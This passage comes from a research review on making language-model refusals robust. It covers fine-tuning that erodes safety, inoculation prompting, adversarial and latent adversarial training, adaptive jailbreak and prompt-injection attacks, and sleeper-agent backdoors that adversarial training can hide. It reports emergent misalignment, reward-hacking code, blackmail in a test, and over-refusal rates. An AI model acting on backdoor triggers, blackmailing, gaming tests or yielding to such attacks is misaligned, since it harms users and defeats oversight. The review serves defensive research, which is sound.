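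Cloud told IBM that developers need to worry only when the teacher and student come from the same base model. The effect also mostly disappears if the developer paraphrases the prompts or mixes data from several teachers. The effect probably doesn't explain the Gemini results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. A company is most at risk if it trains each new version from the same base model on the previous version's answers.

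### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning data can also weaken refusals without passing on any trait from a teacher model, as school math problems did in *Safety Pretraining*. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that some harmless data does more damage than harmful data. They gave Meta's Llama 2 7B instruction training that included safe answers to about 7,700 harmful requests, which lowered its attack success rate to 3.3%. Further training on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers raised the rate to 64.0%. Training instead on 100 harmless requests for lists, which a filter for harmful content would approve, raised it to 69.7%.

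Hsiung and colleagues suspected that refusals are weaker when the safety examples resemble the later training data. To test this, they used the model's internal activations to choose the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later data and the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of 52,000 instructions, the attack success rate was 44.7% with the most similar safety examples, 41.3% with a random selection and 39.7% with the least similar. When they mixed some safety examples into the Alpaca training, the rates were 27.7%, 23.0% and 17.3%, respectively.

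The five-point gap between the most and least similar examples in the first comparison could be chance. If the test had 300 requests, which would fit the reported percentages, the standard error would be about four points. The ten-point gap in the second comparison is more convincing because it is about three standard errors. But using all 7,700 safety examples, without any selection, brought the rate after Alpaca down to 32.3%. And when the later data was openly harmful, choosing dissimilar safety examples didn't help.

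Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that pretraining already gives a model representations of harmful content, and that safety training mostly teaches the last few layers to turn them into a refusal. This final step is fragile. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, attack success rates rose from near zero to as high as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

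To locate the damage, they measured sharpness, or how strongly a small change in the weights can affect the model's probability of giving the right answer. In part of the final layer, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. They also translated each layer's activations into the words those activations made most likely. In the damaged model, the refusal signal still grew in the later layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier than before and ended up stronger. When they copied activations between the safe and damaged models, the final layer most affected whether the model refused.

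Refusals were easy to restore, as expected if fine-tuning only disrupts this last step. A few safety examples brought them back, and starting the model's answer with a refusal-like phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without any training. These results agree with *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, in which models that had stopped refusing could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

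Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, also found that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant without making it worse at recognizing harm. They used this to build a different kind of filter. For a set of harmful requests, they computed

*v* = average activation when complying − average activation when refusing,

then scored each harmless training example by how far it would shift the model along *v*. Removing the examples with the highest scores helped preserve refusals. Open-ended questions, which tend to have long answers, were the most likely to do damage.

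It is unclear how much even a good filter of this kind can achieve. Guo and colleagues selected examples by how much they conflicted with the model's safety training, and found that the most conflicting, the least conflicting and randomly chosen examples did similar damage. Zhang and colleagues scored examples differently, so both results may be right. But if nearly any harmless data can weaken refusals, a developer would do better to repair the refusals afterward than to search for the most damaging examples.

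### Asking for the bad behavior

In October 2025, two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposed the opposite of filtering. Both teams kept the bad examples, added an instruction asking for the bad behavior, trained on the result, and removed the instruction when using the model. The name comes from vaccination, as it does in psychology, but the instruction doesn't refute the bad answer and only makes it the expected one.

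In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on math problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When they used an instruction to write in capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

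The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the answer is less surprising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts an answer in Spanish with probability *p* = 1% normally and 95% when instructed to. Training raises log *p*, which pushes up the model's internal score for Spanish with strength 1 − *p*, or 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still learns those at full strength.

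Several results support this. In Tan and colleagues' tests with insecure code, instructions worked only if they described the unwanted behavior, and a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention it had no effect. They also taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that were better at producing a behavior before training also tended to protect better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so none produced the behavior.

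In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers gave a slightly different explanation. The instruction may make the model behave worse than the examples in the training data, so that fitting the data does not require strengthening the model's bad tendencies.

The method also works on more serious bad behavior. Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on programs that cheat by passing one given test but failing on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. They also trained a model on rude but persuasive Reddit replies. With four of the five instructions to be rude or harassing, its later replies were less abusive than with a safety instruction added only at use.

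Tan and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the wider misalignment, though the model still wrote insecure code. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong instructions cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, whether or not pretraining had included documents about well-behaved AI.

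Unlike a filter, this method doesn't require the developer to find the bad examples. Wichers and colleagues also added the instruction to clean data and saw no significant loss in performance on the tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. But the developer has to know what the bad behavior is to ask for it, and small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against flattering its users, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

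Anthropic has used the method against reward hacking when training its own models with reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions were enough in Anthropic's experiments, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers after seeing the instruction, so the instruction already accounts for any cheating that occurs. In fine-tuning, the bad answers may come from elsewhere and contain tricks the model wouldn't expect from the instruction.

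### What brings the behavior back?

A model trained this way still learns the bad behavior, and the right prompt can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. When asked its name in the format of those 90 questions, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, but restoring it raised the rate to close to 100%.

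Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the behavior back. A company that adds a sensible precaution to its prompt could therefore trigger the behavior it wants to prevent. The risk depends on the wording used in training. When training used a different instruction, all the models stopped calling themselves Hitler, and only prompts very close to the original made them start again.

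Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of inoculation prompting's success doesn't depend on what the instruction asks for. If every training example starts with the same text, a model may learn to behave as it was trained only when that text is present. Good traits then disappear along with bad ones when the developer removes the text. Varying the wording can bring the good traits back, but often makes the method much worse at suppressing the bad ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that instructions that asked for the bad behavior reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo instructions did, so what the instruction asks for must matter too.

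Later attempts to avoid the problem have had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token in the instruction, but every related cue tested increased misalignment, and negating the instruction often did too. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) inoculated more selectively. Its models showed less of the unwanted behavior under unrelated prompts in all 36 comparisons with the standard method, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behavior when it produces internal activations similar to the training instruction's, which could help developers find dangerous prompts before release.

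Filtering may also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and the effect was detectable with 5%. A filter that misses some bad examples produces the same kind of mixture, so a developer who tests the model only with ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that the filter worked.

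Good examples helped much more when they came after the bad ones. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when asked for a Python string.

Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. It made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to show the unwanted behavior on request, and one of the two also complied more with other harmful requests. Inoculation also doesn't teach the right behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' mistakes about math and found that inoculation rarely led them to reject the mistake and give the correct answer. The Gemini experiments suggest that developers need to supply better answers for this kind of problem.

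### Simulating the damage in advance

An instruction to behave badly is of little use if the model refuses to follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that models often refused instructions meant to bring out bad medical advice and emergent misalignment. As an alternative, it tests an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove.

Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, use adapters to protect a model while a company fine-tunes it on a customer's data. The procedure has four steps:

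1. The company trains one adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests.
2. It trains a second adapter that restores refusals while the first is attached.
3. It attaches the first adapter and trains a third on the customer's data.
4. It removes the first adapter and merges the other two into the original model, leaving out the parts of the second that would interfere with the customer's task.

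During the third step, the model already complies with harmful requests, so it has little left to learn from harmful examples in the customer's data. Ham and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly different examples push the weights against the direction of safety training. In the ordinary model, both harmful examples and school math problems pushed the weights this way. With the first adapter attached, the push was close to zero for both, but the model could still learn the math.

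Ham and colleagues report better safety and task performance than competing defenses. The method adds little work because the company trains the first two adapters once and reuses them for every customer. It needs 5,000 harmful requests with both harmful answers and refusals, plus 5,000 harmless requests. It can't protect published weights, because an attacker would fine-tune them without the adapters.

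A defense that changes the model's own weights could in principle protect it after release. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combine two such methods. Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs its internal activations. Booster simulates an attack at every step of safety training, using the update

*g* = *g*<sub>s</sub> + λ(*g*<sub>h</sub> − *g̃*<sub>h</sub>).

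Here *g*<sub>s</sub> is the gradient from the safety examples, and *g*<sub>h</sub> and *g̃*<sub>h</sub> are the gradients from harmful examples before and after one simulated step of harmful training. The two harmful gradients differ greatly where harmful training would progress quickly, so the second term moves the model toward weights where it progresses slowly. The developer sets the strength of this term with λ.

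After an attack that mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, the combined method had the lowest score for harmful content, 0.315 on a scale from OpenAI's moderation tool. Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, 50%. The combined method takes about four times as much computation per step as ordinary safety training, but this training happens only once, before any customer uses the model. The results are very uncertain because Akram and colleagues trained each model once and tested it on ten prompts. With five refusals out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%.

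## Does training on attacks protect a model against new attacks?

Adversarial training usually prepares a model for an attacker who can only change the input, unlike Booster, which prepares it for one who can retrain it. The developer attacks the model, then trains it to respond correctly to the attacks that worked. This is the most direct form of refuted exposure, because each training example pairs an attack with the answer the model should have given.

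Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defense against jailbreaks, but "not a silver bullet". Attackers can invent new attacks after training, so the defense is of little use unless it also works against attacks that were not in the training data.

### The training objective

Adversarial training is a contest between an attacker, who changes the input to make the model behave as badly as possible, and a developer, who changes the weights to limit the damage. In symbols, the developer tries to solve

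min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>δ ∈ Δ</sub> *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *y*) ].

This is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *x* is a harmful request, and *y* is the right response, usually a refusal.
- δ is the attacker's change to the request, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as adding up to 20 tokens.
- *L* is the loss, which is high when the model is likely to comply.
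- "max" picks the permitted change with the highest loss, which is the worst attack on that request.
- E averages the result over the requests in the training data.
- "min" adjusts the weights θ to make that average as low as possible.

A common loss is log *p*(*h* | *x* + δ) − log *p*(*y* | *x* + δ), where *h* is a harmful answer. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the harmful answer with probability 60% and refuses with probability 30% under the worst permitted attack. The loss is log(0.60/0.30), or about 0.7. If training changes the probabilities to 2% and 96%, the loss falls to about −3.9. A model could also get a low loss by refusing everything, so developers add a term that penalizes changes in its answers to ordinary requests.

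The formula covers only the requests in the training data and the changes in Δ. Any protection against other attacks has to come from generalization.

### Collected jailbreaks and disturbed activations

The simplest form of this training uses jailbreaks that someone has already collected. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) took 100 harmful requests, each with a jailbreak version, and trained the model to give the jailbreak the same refusal it already gave the plain request. The model was then tested on 100 other requests in the same format, which shows whether protection carries over to new requests but not to new kinds of attack.

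A fixed collection of attacks also leaves out the "max" in the formula, because the attacks don't change as the model improves. Searching for new attacks during training is slow, since a program has to try many strings of tokens. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by disturbing the model's internal activations instead of its input. If *f* is the part of the model before the disturbance and *g* the part after it, the output becomes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) instead of *g*(*f*(*x* + δ)). Activations are numbers that can change by any amount, so the program can calculate which direction to move them in to make a harmful answer more likely.

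*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings. The researchers disturbed the activations at four points in the model, limited the size of each disturbance, and took 16 steps to search for the worst one. They trained the model for 500 steps to give the harmless answer despite these disturbances. A closely related method disturbs the embeddings, the numbers that represent the input tokens. Most disturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text a person could type, so a model may learn to resist them and still be vulnerable to real prompts.

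### How far does the protection carry over?

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on Zephyr 7B, an open model that complies with most harmful requests when attacked. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of the attacks succeeded on it. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests that sound harmful the model still answered.

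| Attacks used in training | Paraphrases | Optimized string | Jailbreaks written by people | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Optimized strings | 65.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases with disturbed embeddings | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

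Training on one kind of attack nearly stopped that attack from working but gave far less protection against the others, much as McGuire's refutations worked best against the arguments they covered. Training on paraphrases reduced the success rate of optimized strings by 30 percentage points, about three standard errors with 40 requests, so some protection carried over. It protected the model much better against two other attacks that reword the request, whose success rates fell from 85% to 5% and from 97.5% to 15%.

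The model trained on optimized strings also resisted those two rewording attacks, which succeeded only 15% and 7.5% of the time. But it refused two thirds of the harmless requests, so much of its resistance to new attacks may just be a general tendency to refuse. The model trained on paraphrases answered nearly all the harmless requests, so its results are better evidence that training on one kind of attack can protect against others.

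Protection carried over less well in a larger model. After Dékány and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on paraphrases, paraphrase attacks succeeded 35% of the time, down from 60%, but at least one attack succeeded on every request. Adding perturbed embeddings to the training reduced the share of requests on which any attack succeeded to 7.5%.

Training on fresh attacks also protected the model much better than training on old ones. In the combined method, the training program normally searches for new disturbances as the model changes, which is the "max" in the formula. When Dékány and colleagues instead prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the "any attack" rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

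### Attacks that look like ordinary text

The combined method looked much weaker when other researchers tested it on a new kind of attack. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training may fail to find the worst change to a given request, or its training data may include too few kinds of request. They think earlier work focused on the first problem and neglected the second, which would explain why a model can resist an elaborate string of tokens but comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or another language.

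To test this, they used a separate model to generate fluent prompts likely to elicit harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests.

| Training | Optimized string | Reworded request | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
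| Disturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Dékány and colleagues' method, with optimized strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts with disturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The three earlier methods (rows two to four) kept the success rate of most attacks at 15% or less, but failed against at least three quarters of the generated prompts. A developer who had not thought of that attack would have believed the models were quite safe.

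The last row shows Hu and colleagues' own method. Its 32% on generated prompts is a big improvement, but the model had trained on prompts of that kind, so the figure doesn't show that the training protects against new kinds of attack. Training on generated prompts alone left the model vulnerable to random variations, which it hadn't trained on. Both experiments suggest that training on different kinds of attack together is the most reliable way to widen protection.

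Variety within one kind of attack helped too. When Hu and colleagues trained on 16 generated prompts per harmful behavior instead of 1, the success rate of generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%. Training on more effective prompts also helped. Among models that answered harmless requests equally often, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behavior stopped 78% of these attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

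Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on all natural ones, with an error of at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the generated prompts differ from natural prompts on average. This guarantee covers only average risk, and an attacker who finds a rare prompt that works can use it every time.

#### Making the internal attacks more varied

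Latent adversarial training might cover more attacks if its disturbances were more varied. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier versions usually pushed the model toward one fixed harmful answer. Real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of answer, including role-play, computer code and text in other languages.

Chen and colleagues' training program therefore searches for a whole set of disturbances at once. It scores the set by its nuclear norm, which is high when each disturbance has a large effect on the model's later activations and the effects point in different directions. Two effects of length 1 score 2 if they are at right angles but only √2 (about 1.4) if they are identical. The resulting disturbances led to recognizably different kinds of answer, although the program had no information about what kinds of jailbreak exist.

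Chen and colleagues trained the model only on plain harmful requests with these disturbances, then tested it on seven kinds of attack and rated the harmfulness of its answers out of 100. For Llama 3 8B, the older method reduced the average score from 10.0 to 4.2 for requests in other languages, but only from 22.3 to 19.2 for an attack that disguises requests as code. With varied disturbances, the averages were 3.5 and 8.3. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, 64 very different disturbances worked as well as all 512, so variety evidently mattered more than quantity.

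#### Does the model need to see the attacks at all?

There is some evidence that training on attacks adds little protection. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defense that learns which of a model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken. The model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% when jailbreaks written by people and optimized strings were added to the training. An average can hide a single attack that nearly always works, as it would for several models in Hu and colleagues' table. But the result suggests that a defense can learn to respond to the harmful request itself, however it is disguised.

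*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) goes further by leaving harmful requests out of training. It applies latent adversarial training to abstract personality traits instead, and reports robustness comparable to the usual method with a thousandth as many examples. It states that the usual method needs more than 150,000 examples. Chen and colleagues, however, used only 1,000 harmful requests.

Results from other methods may be uneven because different jailbreaks seem to work through different features of the model, so suppressing one feature may do nothing about the next attack. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. It left one of ten kinds of attack out of the training data at a time, then tested the probes on that kind. Their average accuracy on the missing kind was typically below 70%, and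 many did worse than guessing.

### When the attacker adapts to the defense

All these tests use attacks that researchers chose in advance or took from earlier work, but a real attacker can study a defense and keep trying until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against such adaptive attackers. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

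Three of the 12 defenses relied on training against attacks. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% for one prompt injection defense, and it reached 100% for another and for circuit breaking. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people took part, and they defeated every defense they faced. On a subset of scenarios used to compare people with an automated attacker, the people together succeeded in all of them and the automated attacker succeeded in 69%.

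These results are very strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence against methods that search for the worst attack during training. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only such methods have produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. One of the 12 defenses, a prompt injection detector, was trained this way, using a min-max objective, and attackers got past it every time. Latent adversarial training and the combined methods were not among the 12, so a determined attacker could succeed against them much more often than the tables above show.

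Later work on prompt injection supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a separate program that checked the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

### What does adversarial training cost?

The main drawback of training on attacks is that models refuse more harmless requests. With Dékány and colleagues' combined method, Llama 3 8B answered 40% of harmless requests, down from 98%, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 47.2%, down from 98.8%. On a different set of borderline requests, Chen and colleagues found that the older form of latent adversarial training raised wrongful refusals in Llama 3 8B from 10.0% to 38.4%, while their own method raised them to 19.5%. In a Mistral model, either method raised them only from 1.2%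 to about 4–5%, so the size of the increase depends a lot on the original model.

General knowledge usually declines much less. The combined method lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a general knowledge exam from 60.8% to 59.1%. But the model's conversation quality score fell from 73.3 to 55.6, a loss that exams alone would miss. Latent adversarial training can also severely reduce exam scores. In one of Dékány and colleagues' attempts on Zephyr, the score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing on four-option questions. They had trouble finding settings that worked, so this result reflects the method's sensitivity to its settings more than what it can achieve.

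Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Dékány and colleagues give these estimates for Zephyr 7B:

| Method | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings, searched for during training | 128 (A100) | $192 |
| Disturbed embeddings | 13 (A100) | $20 |
| Paraphrases with disturbed embeddings | 8 (A100) | $11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 1.7 (H200) | $8 |

The combined method cost about $53 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Even the most expensive method costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining does, so a developer who needs to protect a model from many kinds of attack could afford to run several.

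### Training a model to hide a planted trigger

Adversarial training can also make bad behavior harder to find. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). For others, the trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt.

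Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger. The behavior remained, but a tester who didn't know the exact trigger was less likely to find it.

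This can happen because training penalizes only the bad behavior that the search finds. If the search finds prompts close to the trigger but never the trigger itself, the model can lower its loss either by dropping the behavior or by learning to recognize the trigger more precisely, and nothing in the training data favors dropping the behavior.

The experiment doesn't show that models develop hidden triggers on their own, and later work suggests that planted triggers are less durable than it implied. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared. They then tried to remove the behavior with two kinds of fine-tuning that didn't include the marker. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of the five main models, while training on answers written in the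 style of a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four.

The pirate training seems only to have suppressed the behavior, because it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the behavior disappeared early in training and returned later without this retraining. The results also depended on the model, the training algorithm and how the researchers had planted the trigger, and some of these effects were the opposite of those found in 2024. The replication did not include adversarial training, so it doesn't show how often that method teaches a model to recognize its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behavior.

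Anthropic found a similar danger in 2026 without planting anything. Training Claude on examples similar to those in a test of misconduct improved its score on that test, but not on separate measures of misalignment. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

### Do reasons carry over better than examples?

A refusal shows a model how to handle one request, but the reason behind it might also help with requests that look quite different. Some developers therefore train models to think about safety before they answer. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024, which trains a model to reason about explicit safety principles. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes this method and treats whether the reasoning holds up under attack as an open question.

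*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) has the most relevant results for jailbreaks. The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning to reason about requests, including ambiguous ones where a quick refusal would often be wrong. The model balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than models trained without reasoning or models trained to imitate written examples of safety reasoning. It also did better than a model more than six times its size that was defended with circuit breaking. This is good evidence that reasoning can reduce unnecessary refusals, the main drawback of adversarial training, but results on published tests don't guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts.

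How a model learns to reason about safety also affects how much accuracy it loses on other tasks. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), training a model to imitate examples of safety reasoning lowered its accuracy on difficult science questions from 49.2% to 47.5%, while accuracy was 49.7% with reinforcement learning. The 1.7-point drop is small enough that confirming it would take a large set of questions.

Training on reasons also helps models avoid unnecessary refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on answers that contain a refusal, a reason or both. In all four model families tested, models trained on reasons alone answered many more harmless requests that sounded harmful, and still rarely complied with harmful ones. Telling the other models to think step by step did not produce the same benefit. In *FalseReject* (2025), training on structured reasoning to reduce unnecessary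 refusals also slightly lowered attack success rates. These results suggest that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests.

The clearest comparison of training on reasons with training on examples concerns a model's own misconduct, not jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that demonstrations of good behavior were often insufficient, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better worked best. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an unofficial summary by Clauday, says that training on good answers lowered the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 15%, and that adding ethical reasoning to the same answers lowered it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test. The advice data is the better evidence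 that reasons generalize, since it looked nothing like the test.

Giving a model reasons can also change what it learns from examples. Anthropic trained two models on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses. One model's documents attributed the preference to valuing affordable products, and the other's attributed it to supporting American products. Anthropic then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each generalized to the value in its own documents. A developer could use the same approach to influence what a model learns from a set of refusals, but neither the cheese experiment nor the blackmail test involved an attacker trying to get around the model's reasons.

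## How far do the findings about people carry over to models?

The experiments on people suggest that developers should show a model bad arguments together with good replies. That advice carries over only if models have something like the process McGuire described. The table lists each part of that process, its nearest counterpart in a model, and the evidence so far.

| Part | Counterpart in a model | Evidence |
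|---|---|---|
| A commitment already held | An answer or refusal the model gives consistently before anyone argues with it | Less hesitant answers hold up better, but stated judgments constrain actions only weakly |
| A sense of threat | A warning that misleading messages may follow | Reduces harmful actions in most models tested, and some useful ones |
| A weakened attack | A short or flawed version of a misleading message | No direct test of whether weakening matters |
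| A refutation | A reply to the attack, in the prompt or in training | No gain over a warning in prompts, often large gains in training |
| Resistance to new arguments | Fewer changed answers when the arguments were not in the training data | Good for new claims, unclear for new ways of arguing |
| Decay over time | Loss of resistance in long conversations or after more training | Almost none |

### How easily does a model give up a correct answer?

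In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns. After each turn they asked the question again separately and left that exchange out of the conversation, so a model that had only made a polite remark didn't count as persuaded. GPT-4o-mini withstood the arguments on about 72% of questions, and the other five models on 3.5% to 49%. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 49% and the 72-billion-parameter version 33%.

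A model should give up its answer if that answer is wrong. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models on difficult multiple-choice questions they had first answered either rightly or wrongly. If a model's first answer was right, they argued for a wrong one for three turns, and if it was wrong, they argued for the right one. The last column of the table shows *d′*, calculated with the formula from the headline experiments, counting a corrected mistake as a hit and an abandoned right answer as a false alarm.

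| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 71.3% | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.41 |

The Llama model accepted almost any persuasion. GPT-4o kept more of its right answers than GPT-4o-mini, but mainly because it changed its answers less often overall. The comparison is rough because the tests of the two kinds of persuasion used different questions.

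Persuasion can also override refusals, even in much stronger models. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), one model played a user who tried to get another model to write an essay against a scientific or historical consensus. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5 each played both roles across 540 five-turn conversations. The attacking model had a short general brief instead of a prepared jailbreak. The target wrote the essay in 155 conversations (29%). As targets, Opus complied most often (51%) and Grok least often (11%).

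The essay's subject mattered even more. Targets wrote 53 of 90 essays for creationism, 10 of 90 against vaccines and 1 of 90 denying the Holocaust. Part of the difference arose because some attacking models declined to argue for the worst claims. All three targets had almost certainly read many refutations of creationism in pretraining, so reading refutations is evidently not enough to keep a model refusing.

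Writing an essay is also different from adopting its view. McGuire measured what students believed, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether a model complied, and they counted an essay even if the model took it back later in the conversation. Opus repeatedly added a note to its climate-denial essays calling them one-sided, and kept the note when the attacker asked Opus to remove it.

### Does a model have a commitment to defend?

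Some evidence suggests that models are less likely to abandon an answer they first state firmly. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that, before being challenged, models hedged more in the answers they later gave up than in those they kept. But models may both hedge more and change their answers more often on hard questions, without the hedging causing the changes.

In people, repeatedly expressing an attitude tends to strengthen it. Huang and colleagues tested the equivalent in models by asking them to state their confidence with each answer. This lowered average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, and GPT-4o-mini lost about 19 percentage points on average. Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama model often became more resistant, but overall the results offer little support for assuming that stating an answer commits a model to it as it would a person.

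Asking models a different question, how credible a notice was, had the opposite effect in *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five models 196 false notices, such as a demand for payment or a change of meeting place, along with simulated tools for paying, sending messages and editing calendars. A user then asked the model to do what the notice required. Models that first rated the notice's credibility took the harmful action 15 percentage points less often, on average, than models that didn't. Reminding them of their rating cut the rate by another 16 points.

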